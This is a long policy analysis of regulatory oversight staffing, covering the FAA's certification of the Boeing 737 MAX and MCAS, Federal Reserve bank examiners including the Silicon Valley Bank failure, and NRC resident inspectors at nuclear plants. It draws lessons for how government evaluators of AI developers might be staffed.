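These ratios somewhat exaggerate how outnumbered the FAA was, because other FAA offices also worked on the MAX, including one that assessed pilot training. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* gives a lower number of delegates, about 1,000. The number may have fallen since, or the sources may count delegates differently.

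Boeing's 1,500 people were also supposed to act for the FAA. If they had all acted independently of Boeing, delegation would have given the government a very large staff. An AI developer's safety researchers have no such duty to the public, so an evaluator they outnumbered 33 to one would be in a weaker position than the FAA was on paper.

The FAA office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner families, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. They had to judge the work the FAA had kept for itself and also audit the delegates.

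### How MCAS passed certification

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

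Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed maneuvers. During flight testing, it found that the plane also handled unacceptably near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power to move the stabilizer.

The House committee's Democratic staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and found several occasions when Boeing employees knew about a problem or a change and the FAA did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the certification documents and described what FAA engineers could have learned from them.

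| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic | The committee found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra costs, certification work and pilot training. A delegate agreed | The committee found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
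| December 2015 | A delegate asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | The certification documents did not make the sensor inputs clear |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful low-speed version | Within hours, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate did not tell the FAA |

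The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual. It also acknowledged that Boeing broke no rules by not disclosing some of this information, such as the 2012 simulator result.

That result mattered because the safety case for MCAS depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allowed one second for a pilot to recognize a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily correct. A pilot who took 10 seconds would have to correct more than twice as much movement.

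The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance, and research by the FAA and NASA had found that pilots often took much longer. The day before the first crash, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on the same plane. The crew regained control with help from a third pilot, who happened to be traveling in the cockpit and told them which switches to use.

Boeing's calculation of how often MCAS might fail was also questionable. The company had to show that a failure it classed as "hazardous" had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the plane was flying in certain conditions. MCAS could then fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and still meet the target (1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000). The reviewers noted that this was not the industry's standard approach, and thought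 Boeing had used guidance meant for choosing flight tests. Because the multiplication is correct, it takes an experienced engineer to recognize that the 1 in 1,000 shouldn't be included.

### Which failures more staff would have fixed

A staff shortage at the FAA probably contributed to how much it delegated to Boeing. The agency originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then handed them to Boeing's delegates. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a lack of resources may have left too few FAA specialists on the program. It recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that staffing concerns would not affect its decisions to keep work.

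While the certification was under way, the DOT Office of Inspector General warned about staffing in its October 2015 audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*. More than five years later, engineers in the Boeing office still struggled to balance certification with supervision, according to the inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

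With more people, the FAA could have kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS documents. The international reviewers believed that its involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Their judgment is informed but hypothetical, and it assumes the FAA would have learned more than the documents contained. Boeing hadn't updated some of them to describe the low-speed version of MCAS, so an extra engineer who read only what Boeing submitted could have approved the same dangerous system.

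The office had too little experience. Of its 24 engineers, six were senior and 18 were at working level. The reviewers couldn't determine how many of the 18 had only just started, but they worried that training new engineers would take up the senior staff's time. If the FAA had quickly hired another 18 working-level engineers, each senior engineer would have had six to guide instead of three. The office would have come closer to headcount parity, but might have become worse at its job for a year or two.

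The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. These specialists were the most likely to question the four-second assumption, which came from the FAA's own guidance. Hiring more engineers who accepted that guidance would not have helped much.

Direct FAA review had failed before. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment hadn't considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission when it reviewed the assessment. More reviews of the same quality might have missed it too.

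Some people at the FAA had heard of MCAS, but the details were scattered among several documents and went to groups that didn't talk to each other. Because the MAX was legally a modified version of a plane first certified in 1967, many of its documents were revisions of older ones. Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of its failure analysis and kept the important assumptions in internal papers. The FAA also received this material too late to influence the design.

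The reviewers thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special analysis of MCAS if they had fully understood it, which would probably have exposed the danger of the stabilizer overpowering the pilots' controls. This suggests that the FAA's existing engineers had the technical ability to recognize the problem, at least once someone explained the system to them. One engineer assigned to follow MCAS from start to finish might have helped more than 10 spread across separate groups, and a larger staff could even have scattered the information further.

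The FAA was supposed to review new and critical features itself, but it relied on Boeing to identify them. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an older system, which made it look safe to delegate. An AI evaluator who relied on developers' descriptions to decide which models to test would have the same problem.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Delegates with a question had to try to resolve it within Boeing first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify how to meet a documented requirement, and then had to summarize the conversation for their own organization.

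The FAA's small Boeing office had already found evidence of undue pressure by interviewing delegates, and had required Boeing to correct it. More staff could have interviewed more delegates, but delegates also needed protection from retaliation and a way to speak to the government without Boeing's involvement. The FAA could have required both without hiring anyone, though it would have needed some staff to answer delegates' calls.

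According to the House committee, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In both cases the experts had identified what they considered a safety problem, so the agency had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. Neither dispute was about MCAS, and the committee didn't claim that managers had overruled specialists who wanted to fix that system. But a draft survey of FAA staff in 2020 suggests the problem went beyond these two disputes. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

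Hiring another expert does little good if a manager can ignore the expert's advice without explanation. Requiring managers to explain in writing why they overruled a specialist, and making those explanations available to an inspector general or to Congress, would address this problem more directly.

The FAA's penalties were also weak. In 2015, it settled 13 enforcement cases against Boeing for $12 million, plus up to $24 million if the company broke the agreement. Even the full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made during the years when most of the violations occurred. More inspectors could have found more violations, but Boeing would still have paid little for them.

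The FAA's main power over Boeing was its ability to delay a new plane, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Senior managers on the MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The threat of delay gave Boeing a strong reason to satisfy the FAA, but also a reason to make MCAS sound less new than it was. Mandatory testing of AI models before release could give developers the same two incentives.

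### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world delegate work to manufacturers, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend that the FAA stop. Its members thought that even extensive delegation does not have to compromise safety if the FAA stayed involved enough. Boeing's engineers know its planes in more detail than outsiders could, and a government that refused to use their knowledge would have to recreate much of it.

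If the FAA replaced Boeing's delegated staff with 1,500 employees of its own, at an assumed $200,000 each including overheads, it would spend $300 million a year on one company. It would probably have to recruit many of them from Boeing, and their knowledge would become outdated as Boeing developed new planes. They would be more independent than the delegates, but further from the people making design decisions.

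The other main argument for delegation is the safety record. In August 2018, two months before the first MAX crash, the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, accidents killed one passenger on US airlines, which operated more than 10 million flights a year. If delegation made planes badly unsafe, it would be hard to explain why flying became so much safer while manufacturers did so much of the certification work.

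The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it first appears. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control can also prevent crashes, sometimes by making up for a flaw in the design. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the American statistics don't include them, even though the FAA had certified the plane. The record also provides little evidence of how well delegation works for unfamiliar technology, because most certification work concerns familiar parts. The House committee thought the long run of success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

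AI evaluators lack the decades of accident history and established standards that aircraft engineers can draw on, and AI developers and governments are still working out which tests to run. If delegation is safest for well-understood designs, few tests of dangerous AI capabilities would be good candidates for it yet.

The FAA could also have improved its oversight without approaching parity. If it had doubled its engineers from 24 to 48, Boeing would still have had about 31 delegated staff for each one, but the FAA could have assigned four technical staff to each airliner family instead of two. At $200,000 each, the extra 24 engineers would have cost $4.8 million a year. The reviewers noted that other countries have published guidelines on what a manufacturer must present to the authority, typically based on how critical or novel a feature is and on past experience. With similar guidelines,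 a few more experienced engineers could have concentrated on systems such as MCAS.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. In February 2021, Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee that had investigated the MAX, promised to push the FAA to carry out the law without delay (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2021).

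The inspector general's report on weaknesses in certification and delegation found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process for the MAX, so the flaws were partly in the process itself. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the structure of Boeing's delegated unit still didn't make its members independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations, but the inspector general still lists two as open, including one to update the rule for certifying modified versions of older planes.

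Boeing's influence continued under greater scrutiny. When the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. Few planes have probably ever received so much official attention, so a staff shortage is unlikely to explain Boeing's influence.

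The 2020 law also led an FAA Expert Panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. Some interviewees, including delegates, doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation. AVweb reported that Boeing had reorganized the management of its delegated unit, but that fear of retaliation still affected how well the unit's members could do their jobs.

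In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. The accident drew attention to how the FAA supervises Boeing's factories, which is separate from approving its designs. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024), Congress, and the FAA had been receiving complaints about production defects and pressure on factory staff. The Inspector General's audit found the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production "not effective" and made 16 recommendations, all of which the agency accepted, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

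From 2021 to 2023, the FAA carried out more audits of the 737 and 787 factories and Boeing's suppliers than its own rules required, yet problems persisted, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The minimum may have been too low for such a large company, in which case more audits could have helped. But the inspector general doubted whether the audits could show that Boeing followed the rules. If they couldn't, the FAA needed to improve its audits before adding more.

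In September 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) criticized Boeing as lacking candor with the FAA, and the agency as too inclined to react to problems after they occurred.

The FAA nonetheless extended Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 1, 2025, so the company's delegates can keep approving engineering work and carrying out inspections on the government's behalf, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*. If the FAA had ended the program, it would have had to find other people to do that work or make Boeing wait until FAA staff were available.

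## Bank examiners in the United States

American bank examiners work for the regulators, whereas most of the people who check Boeing's designs for the FAA work for Boeing. The number of examiners has sometimes changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to the banks, which has let economists estimate how much examiners matter. When a regional office lost almost all its supervisors in 1983, the lenders it oversaw took more risks, and more of them probably failed as a result. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its supervisors had identified many of its problems.

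### What examiners do

The Federal Reserve is one of several federal agencies that supervise banks. It oversees the holding companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. Its Board of Governors in Washington has the formal authority, but the 12 regional Reserve Banks employ the examiners and decide where they spend their time.

Examiners used to judge the quality of a bank's loans about once a year. Since the early 1990s they have focused more on how banks manage risk, according to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016). They meet managers often, read internal reports and compare each bank's practices with those of its competitors. This work is closer to inspecting an AI developer's conduct than to testing its models.

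Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5. When they find a weakness, they usually start by issuing a confidential instruction called a "matter requiring attention". The bank writes a plan to fix the problem, and the examiners track its progress. If the bank is too slow, the Federal Reserve can issue a public order, impose a fine, or restrict the bank's growth, dividends and acquisitions. The British and American AI testing centers can't do any of this.

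*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) analyzed the hours that Federal Reserve staff recorded at about 770 holding companies between 1998 and 2014. The average company received about 1,500 hours a year, or three-quarters of a full-time examiner. Companies with more than $10 billion in assets received about three times the average, and smaller ones about a fifth of it. Riskier banks also received more hours, with a bank rated 3 receiving nearly four times as many as a bank of the same size rated 1.

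Examiners spend more time on risky banks, so simply comparing examination hours with bank failures is misleading. Examiners can appear to have no effect, or even to cause failures. Researchers therefore look for banks that received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their risk.

Banking offers many cases to compare, because the United States has had thousands of banks that operate under similar rules and file regular financial reports. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the New York Fed, mentions studies that estimated the effects of supervision using a bank's distance from its supervisors' office, or a change in the size at which banks qualify for certain reviews. By contrast, there are only about five frontier AI developers, and there is no agreed measure of how close one has come to a disaster. Outside banking, the best comparable evidence is probably an experiment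 with extra pollution inspections in Gujarat.

### The office that lost its supervisors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were lenders that mostly financed homes. In the early 1980s, 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks oversaw them with two kinds of staff. Examiners worked for a federal board in Washington and checked whether a thrift's books complied with the rules. Supervisors worked for the regional bank, judged whether a thrift's loans and managers were sound, and pressed its directors to correct problems.

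The regional bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered that state and Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas at short notice and offered its staff little help with relocation. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two were field supervisors, and they split almost 500 thrifts, about 250 each. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

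The separate examination staff didn't shrink as sharply, but the move disrupted their work as well. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day instead of several days. A federal order to reduce staff at the end of 1983 then made it harder to recruit replacements. The shortage lasted about two years.

The move to Dallas is useful to researchers because its cause was political. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's congressional delegation had blocked the move until it lost influence. A government survey of the thrifts found that Dallas's only major advantage was being easier to reach. The bank's president had also wanted to keep his supervisors, so their departure wasn't a sign that he thought their work was unimportant.

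Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere in the country, before and after the move. All of them had to follow the same federal rules, so the comparison separates the effects of supervision from those of regulation. The researchers measured risk by the share of assets that thrifts put into commercial property, land development and construction, and subsidiaries allowed to do types of business that the thrifts themselves could not. Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of these investments, and most managers had little experience with them.

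| Outcome | Estimated difference in the district that lost its supervisors |
|---|---|
| Share of assets in risky property investments | About 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher on average, and more than 7 points higher by the end of 1985 |
| Growth in assets | 15% to 21% faster |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | 0.2 to 0.4 points higher |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | About 1 point lower |
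| Probability of failure | 5 points higher, compared with 26% elsewhere |

Capital is the owners' stake in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or the government do. By the mid-1980s, thrifts' official capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets. An average thrift that put an extra 7% of its assets into risky property and lost half of that money would have lost all its capital. The district's thrifts looked slightly stronger in their reports because they made greater use of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which supervisors might have questioned.

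Risky investments at the local thrifts stopped growing relative to those elsewhere in 1986, when the other 11 districts lent 250 staff for a six-week examination campaign. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 total, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The visiting staff had no prior knowledge of the thrifts and little time to learn about them, so their effect is good evidence that the number of examiners mattered.

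The estimate of extra failures is less direct. Kandrac and Schlusche first measured how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure at thrifts in other districts, then applied the results to the extra risk in this one. They estimated that the lost supervision caused about 24 failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars. If the 37 people who left had each cost $200,000 a year in 2018 dollars, keeping them for two more years would have cost about $15 million. That would have been worth the money even if the estimate of losses is far too high.

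Failures also cost more in the district, by between 30 and 48 percentage points as a share of the failed thrift's assets. The district's failed thrifts were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed, which suggests that regulators were slow to close them.

### How far to trust the estimate

Falling oil prices, the most obvious alternative explanation, don't explain the increase in risk-taking. They hurt the oil-dependent economies of Texas and Louisiana in the 1980s, but Kandrac and Schlusche found that thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighboring Missouri, which was in another district. The increase was no larger in Texas than in the rest of the district, so the state's property boom doesn't explain it either.

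Thrifts in the district increased their risks by similar amounts whether they had more or less capital. If a financial shock at the time of the move had caused the increase, the weakest thrifts should have increased their risks the most. Commercial banks in the district, which faced the same local economy but had different supervisors, showed no measurable increase in risky property lending when matched with thrifts of similar size and business.

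These checks make the main result convincing, but there was only one relocation. The researchers calculated their margins of error by county, although the whole district lost its supervisors at once, so the true uncertainty may be larger than they reported. The results on the cost of failures are weaker than those on risk-taking because they compare districts only after thrifts had failed, not the same district before and after the move. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same main conclusions as the draft.

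The district lost experience and leadership as well as headcount. The next year, its share of trainee examiners was about twice the national average. Two supervisors for almost 500 thrifts is also close to having none. The experiment shows that removing most of a small staff can be disastrous, but not whether a regulator with 100 people would achieve much more with 200.

### Banks that receive extra attention

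Smaller differences in attention also seem to affect banks. Hirtle and colleagues studied this using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's districts, which date from 1913 and no longer match the distribution of banks. A bank that would attract little notice in the New York district can be one of the most important in the St. Louis district. In 2014 the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion.

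The researchers found that roughly the five largest companies in each district received more than twice the examiner hours expected for their size, complexity and risk. They matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower by size in other districts. The companies that received more attention had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were less volatile, especially in downturns. They weren't less profitable and didn't grow much more slowly.

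This comparison is probably closer than the thrift experiment to a decision an AI agency might face, because it concerns extra scrutiny for firms that already receive some. But its findings are less certain, because being a large bank in a small market might make a bank safer in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as by giving it a valuable local business to protect. The comparison also excludes the very largest banks, because no similar banks existed elsewhere. Those banks most resemble frontier AI developers, which are few, huge and difficult to compare with other firms.

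Eisenbach and colleagues combined the district ranking with two other sources of variation in examiner hours. Examiners have less time for a bank when other banks in their district need more of it. Regulators also require an examination of small, healthy, simple banks only once every two years, so examiners tend to spend fewer hours on them in the year after an examination. Using all three, the researchers estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank reduces its probability of severe stress (failure or one of the two worst ratings) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. At the riskiest banks, the reduction was about 8 points.

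The effect almost disappeared when the researchers compared banks with more and fewer examiner hours without accounting for why the hours differed. Comparing AI agencies' staffing with the number of incidents at the companies they oversee could mislead in the same way, since governments may hire evaluators in response to growing danger.

### Whether examiners should grow in proportion to banks

Larger banks need more examiners, but Eisenbach and colleagues found that they don't need proportionally more to achieve the same level of safety. In their main estimate, a bank that is 10% larger needs about 6% more examiner hours. The figure depends on which kind of trouble the examiners are trying to prevent.

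| Outcome to prevent | Extra hours for a bank 10% larger | Hours for a bank 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Severe stress | About 5% | 3.3 times as many |
| Failure | About 6% | 4 times as many |
| Very low profits | About 8% | 5.8 times as many |
| If hours had to rise in proportion to size | 10% | 10 times as many |

The last column extends the researchers' formula to a large difference in size, so it is only a rough guide. The economies of scale are statistically clear for severe stress and failure, but not for low profits.

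Suppose a bank with 1,000 employees needs two examiners, and a bank 10 times larger has 10,000 employees. The estimate for failure implies that the larger bank would need about eight examiners to keep its risk the same. It would have 1,250 employees per examiner instead of 500, but its examiners would be no less effective. A fixed ratio of government to company staff would either overstaff the large bank or understaff the small one.

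In practice, though, the hours that examiners spend rise almost in proportion to a bank's size. The researchers say this is because supervisors care more about large banks, whose failures can damage the whole financial system. The larger bank in the example might therefore have nearly 20 examiners, 12 of them there to make it safer than the small bank. So proportional staffing can be sensible, but the argument for it depends on how much harm a failure would do rather than on how many people the bank employs.

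The same argument could justify a large team for a leading AI developer, but the economies of scale may not apply. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that large banks may be easier to keep safe partly because they are more diversified. A larger AI developer's models may instead be more capable and therefore more dangerous, in which case the work of evaluating them could grow faster than the company.

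Because of economies of scale, overseeing several firms also takes more hours than overseeing one firm of the same total size. If a bank split into two equal halves, the two together would need about 32% more hours (2 × 0.5^0.6 = 1.32). An agency responsible for five AI developers would probably need more people than one responsible for a single company of the same total size, since it would have to learn about each developer's systems, policies and staff.

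Moving examiners from one bank to another also has drawbacks. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, examiners' hours at large banks rose by about 90%, while hours at small ones fell by more than 20% after allowing for size and risk. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this made large banks safer but raised the average risk across all banks. Eisenbach (2016) had earlier described how supervisors take time from small banks in periods of distress while keeping their attention to large ones unchanged. An AI agency that moved most of its evaluators to one alarming model could similarly neglect the others.

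### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Many of its depositors were technology companies with balances above the deposit insurance limit. In March 2023 they withdrew their money so quickly that the bank collapsed. In a review published the following month, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also criticized its own supervisors for failing to act forcefully enough.

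| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40%, while the bank grew |
| Late 2021 | Supervisors recognized that its governance and risk management were inadequate for its size |
| Early 2022 | They carried out further examinations |
| August 2022 | They lowered its rating and began work on an enforcement action |
| End of 2022 | The bank had 31 supervisory findings still open |
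| March 2023 | The bank failed before the enforcement action was ready |

News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, an archived news report on the review, gives the figure for hours and also reports that the bank had about three times as many findings as similar banks. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings since 2019. Its examiners could clearly find problems, although a count of findings doesn't distinguish a serious flaw from a minor one.

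Fewer hours may have mattered most before late 2021. The bank was then in a program for regional banks that the Federal Reserve had designed partly to reduce staffing at firms it considered low-risk. The review concluded that supervisors didn't fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew. More time at the bank might have helped. However, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the program's approach hadn't changed to suit a larger and more complex firm (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). Extra examiners using the same approach could have missed the same risks.

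According to the review's chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company), the team responsible for larger banks knew by late 2021 that the bank's governance was inadequate. A shortage of information was therefore no longer the main obstacle, yet the team didn't lower the governance rating until August 2022, seven months before the bank failed. More examiners might have added to the 31 open findings without making the bank fix any of them. In the checking model, this is a case where checks succeed but the penalty comes too late to deter anyone.

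Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. In some cases they took no action, according to a passage quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Bankregblog was somewhat skeptical of this explanation, and there is good reason to think it is incomplete. The Federal Reserve noted in its own review that the inspector general examined 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but hadn't acted in time. Slow action was therefore a problem well before the pressure that staff described.

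A witness affiliated with the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, made a somewhat different criticism in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). Speaking in a personal capacity, the witness argued that supervisors had set poor priorities and left known violations unpunished. The witness also called the Federal Reserve's account selective because it omitted details of who had made various decisions and why. A regulator that investigates itself may find it easier to blame a shortage of staff or a predecessor's policy than to identify officials who hesitated.

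Still, a lack of staff can make officials look unwilling to act. If a team has 40% fewer hours and needs twice as much evidence for each conclusion, it will take more than three times as long to reach one (2 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3). Managers could shorten the delay by hiring people or by accepting less evidence. At Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, accepting less evidence would probably have helped more, since the supervisors already had many findings and the bank had little time left. A deadline for lowering the rating or restricting the bank's growth would have forced a decision without requiring new staff.

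AI agencies could have the same difficulty if they gain the power to restrict models. Evaluators might find a dangerous capability, then spend months strengthening their case against a company that disputes the finding. The European AI Office seems particularly likely to face this problem because its decisions have to survive a challenge in court.

### Cutting and rebuilding the staff

The Federal Reserve's supervision headcount fell slightly from 2016 to 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew. The estimates from Eisenbach and colleagues imply that the Fed needed some additional staff to keep risk the same, unless banks had become safer for other reasons. Because of economies of scale, its staff didn't need to grow as fast as the industry's assets.

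People who want fewer examiners can argue that supervision burdens banks. Eisenbach and colleagues found that extra hours made high operating expenses more likely, which may reflect the cost of compliance. Earlier studies have linked tougher supervision to slower growth in lending, although Hirtle and colleagues found little sign of this. Better priorities could also reduce the need for staff. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that supervisors give risky banks too little attention if the aim is to reduce the average probability of distress, and that correcting this could lower the average probability of severe stress by about 0.17 percentage points without extra hours.

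The same estimates suggest that cutting hours by 10% would raise the probability of severe stress by a little over 0.2 points, so better priorities could offset much of a modest cut. This assumes the agency can choose which work to give up. If the specialists with the best offers from banks are the ones who leave, the agency may lose its most valuable work first.

Hiring more examiners may also be worth the money. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated that a 1% increase in the Federal Reserve's supervision budget would have cost $16 million in 2017 and reduced the expected cost of bank failures by about $270 million. The increase would have cost $47 million if two other federal agencies had also needed to grow by 1%. The estimated benefit is probably too high, because it applies an average reduction in the probability of failure to all $19 trillion of supervised assets. The evidence on failures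 comes mostly from small banks, while large banks hold most of the assets. But even a fifth of the estimated benefit would exceed the $47 million cost.

Cuts are also easier to make than to reverse. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervision staff by about 50%, but the number and riskiness of the firms it supervised rose faster at first. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shortage didn't return to its 2006 level until 2014. If the Federal Reserve had been staffed in 2007 as it was in 2014, bank distress would have been about 10% lower over the following years. A regulator that waits for a crisis to hire extra examiners will probably get them too late, though they can look unnecessary in a quiet year.

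The district that lost its supervisors in 1983 could borrow 250 trained people from 11 similar offices, but the American AI testing center, which has about 30 staff, has no comparable group of evaluators to borrow from in the United States.

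## Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and oversees American nuclear power plants, keeps at least two inspectors at every operating plant. These resident inspectors work there every day, among hundreds of the company's employees. Such a small team can be useful because the plant's owner must do most of the work of showing that the plant is safe. But inspectors on site can fail to recognize a hazard. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a resident inspector saw a photograph of rust on the reactor in 2000, and nobody discovered how serious the corrosion was until March 2002.

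### How the program began

The NRC's predecessor started a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and sent 20 inspectors to plants the following year. The program therefore predates the March 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which people often associate with it.

The Three Mile Island accident first delayed the program's expansion, then sped it up. At the end of September 1979, the NRC had 40 inspectors on site instead of the 49 it wanted, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. It planned to have 157 a year later, and by 1981 it had residents at every operating plant. The number of residents has hardly changed since and is now about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

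### What two inspectors do

Residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, and watch tests and repairs. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends, and they make the NRC's first assessment of any accident. They also ask plant employees about safety concerns. A plant worker can go straight to a government inspector in the same building, whereas Boeing's delegates had to raise their questions inside the company first.

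Published comparisons between the number of resident inspectors and the size of a plant's workforce are vague. Reliable Plant's *NRC inspectors watch maintenance, safety practices at Three Mile Island* mentions "hundreds of employees" there. If a plant had 600 employees and two resident inspectors, there would be 300 employees per inspector.

Resident inspectors watch daily operations, while specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for particular inspections. This arrangement was already in place when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed it in *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985). The largest engineering inspection in recent years used a team of six and took 490 hours.

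Resident inspectors and specialists together were supposed to spend 2,018 hours a year on direct inspection at a typical two-reactor site, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's top staff official. That is about one person's working year, and not much more than the 1,500 hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on an average bank holding company.

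### Why so few can be enough

A company can't operate a reactor until it has shown the NRC that it meets the licensing requirements. In October 2026, the NRC made this easier by letting applicants reuse test data from other government programs, but they must still meet every requirement, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Once the plant is running, its owner must correct every violation, including minor ones. Resident inspectors can therefore spend much of their time using the company's records to check whether it finds and fixes its own problems.

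The NRC also chooses what to inspect according to risk. It estimates how much each kind of failure adds to the chance of reactor core damage, then gives more attention to the largest contributors. Fire is one of them, so the standard program called for 16 to 24 fire-protection checks at a site. Radiation protection received only 115 of the 2,018 hours.

The consequences of a problem depend on how serious it is. Inspectors classify a finding of very low safety significance as green, and more serious ones as white, yellow or red. The NRC also places each reactor in one of five performance categories, from "Licensee Response" to "Unacceptable Performance". According to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best category for 2025, where they receive only the standard inspections. The NRC can concentrate its extra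 inspections on the other five.

The greatest threat to a plant's owner is probably a shutdown rather than a fine. After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, its owner, FirstEnergy, paid $28 million in fines, and the plant didn't restart until the NRC confirmed in 2004 that it was ready. Assuming each day of closure cost $1 million, a two-year closure would have cost about $730 million, or 26 times the fines. In the checking model, a penalty that large can deter a company even if inspectors check only a small share of its decisions.

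There is some evidence that daily inspection works better than occasional visits by a team. King reviewed 10 years of findings about how plants identify and correct their problems. Of the 972 findings, 12 were serious enough to be rated white, and the teams that inspected this area every two years found none of those 12. The comparison is a little unfair to the teams, which spent far less time at each plant, but it suggests that serious problems are easier to notice as they develop.

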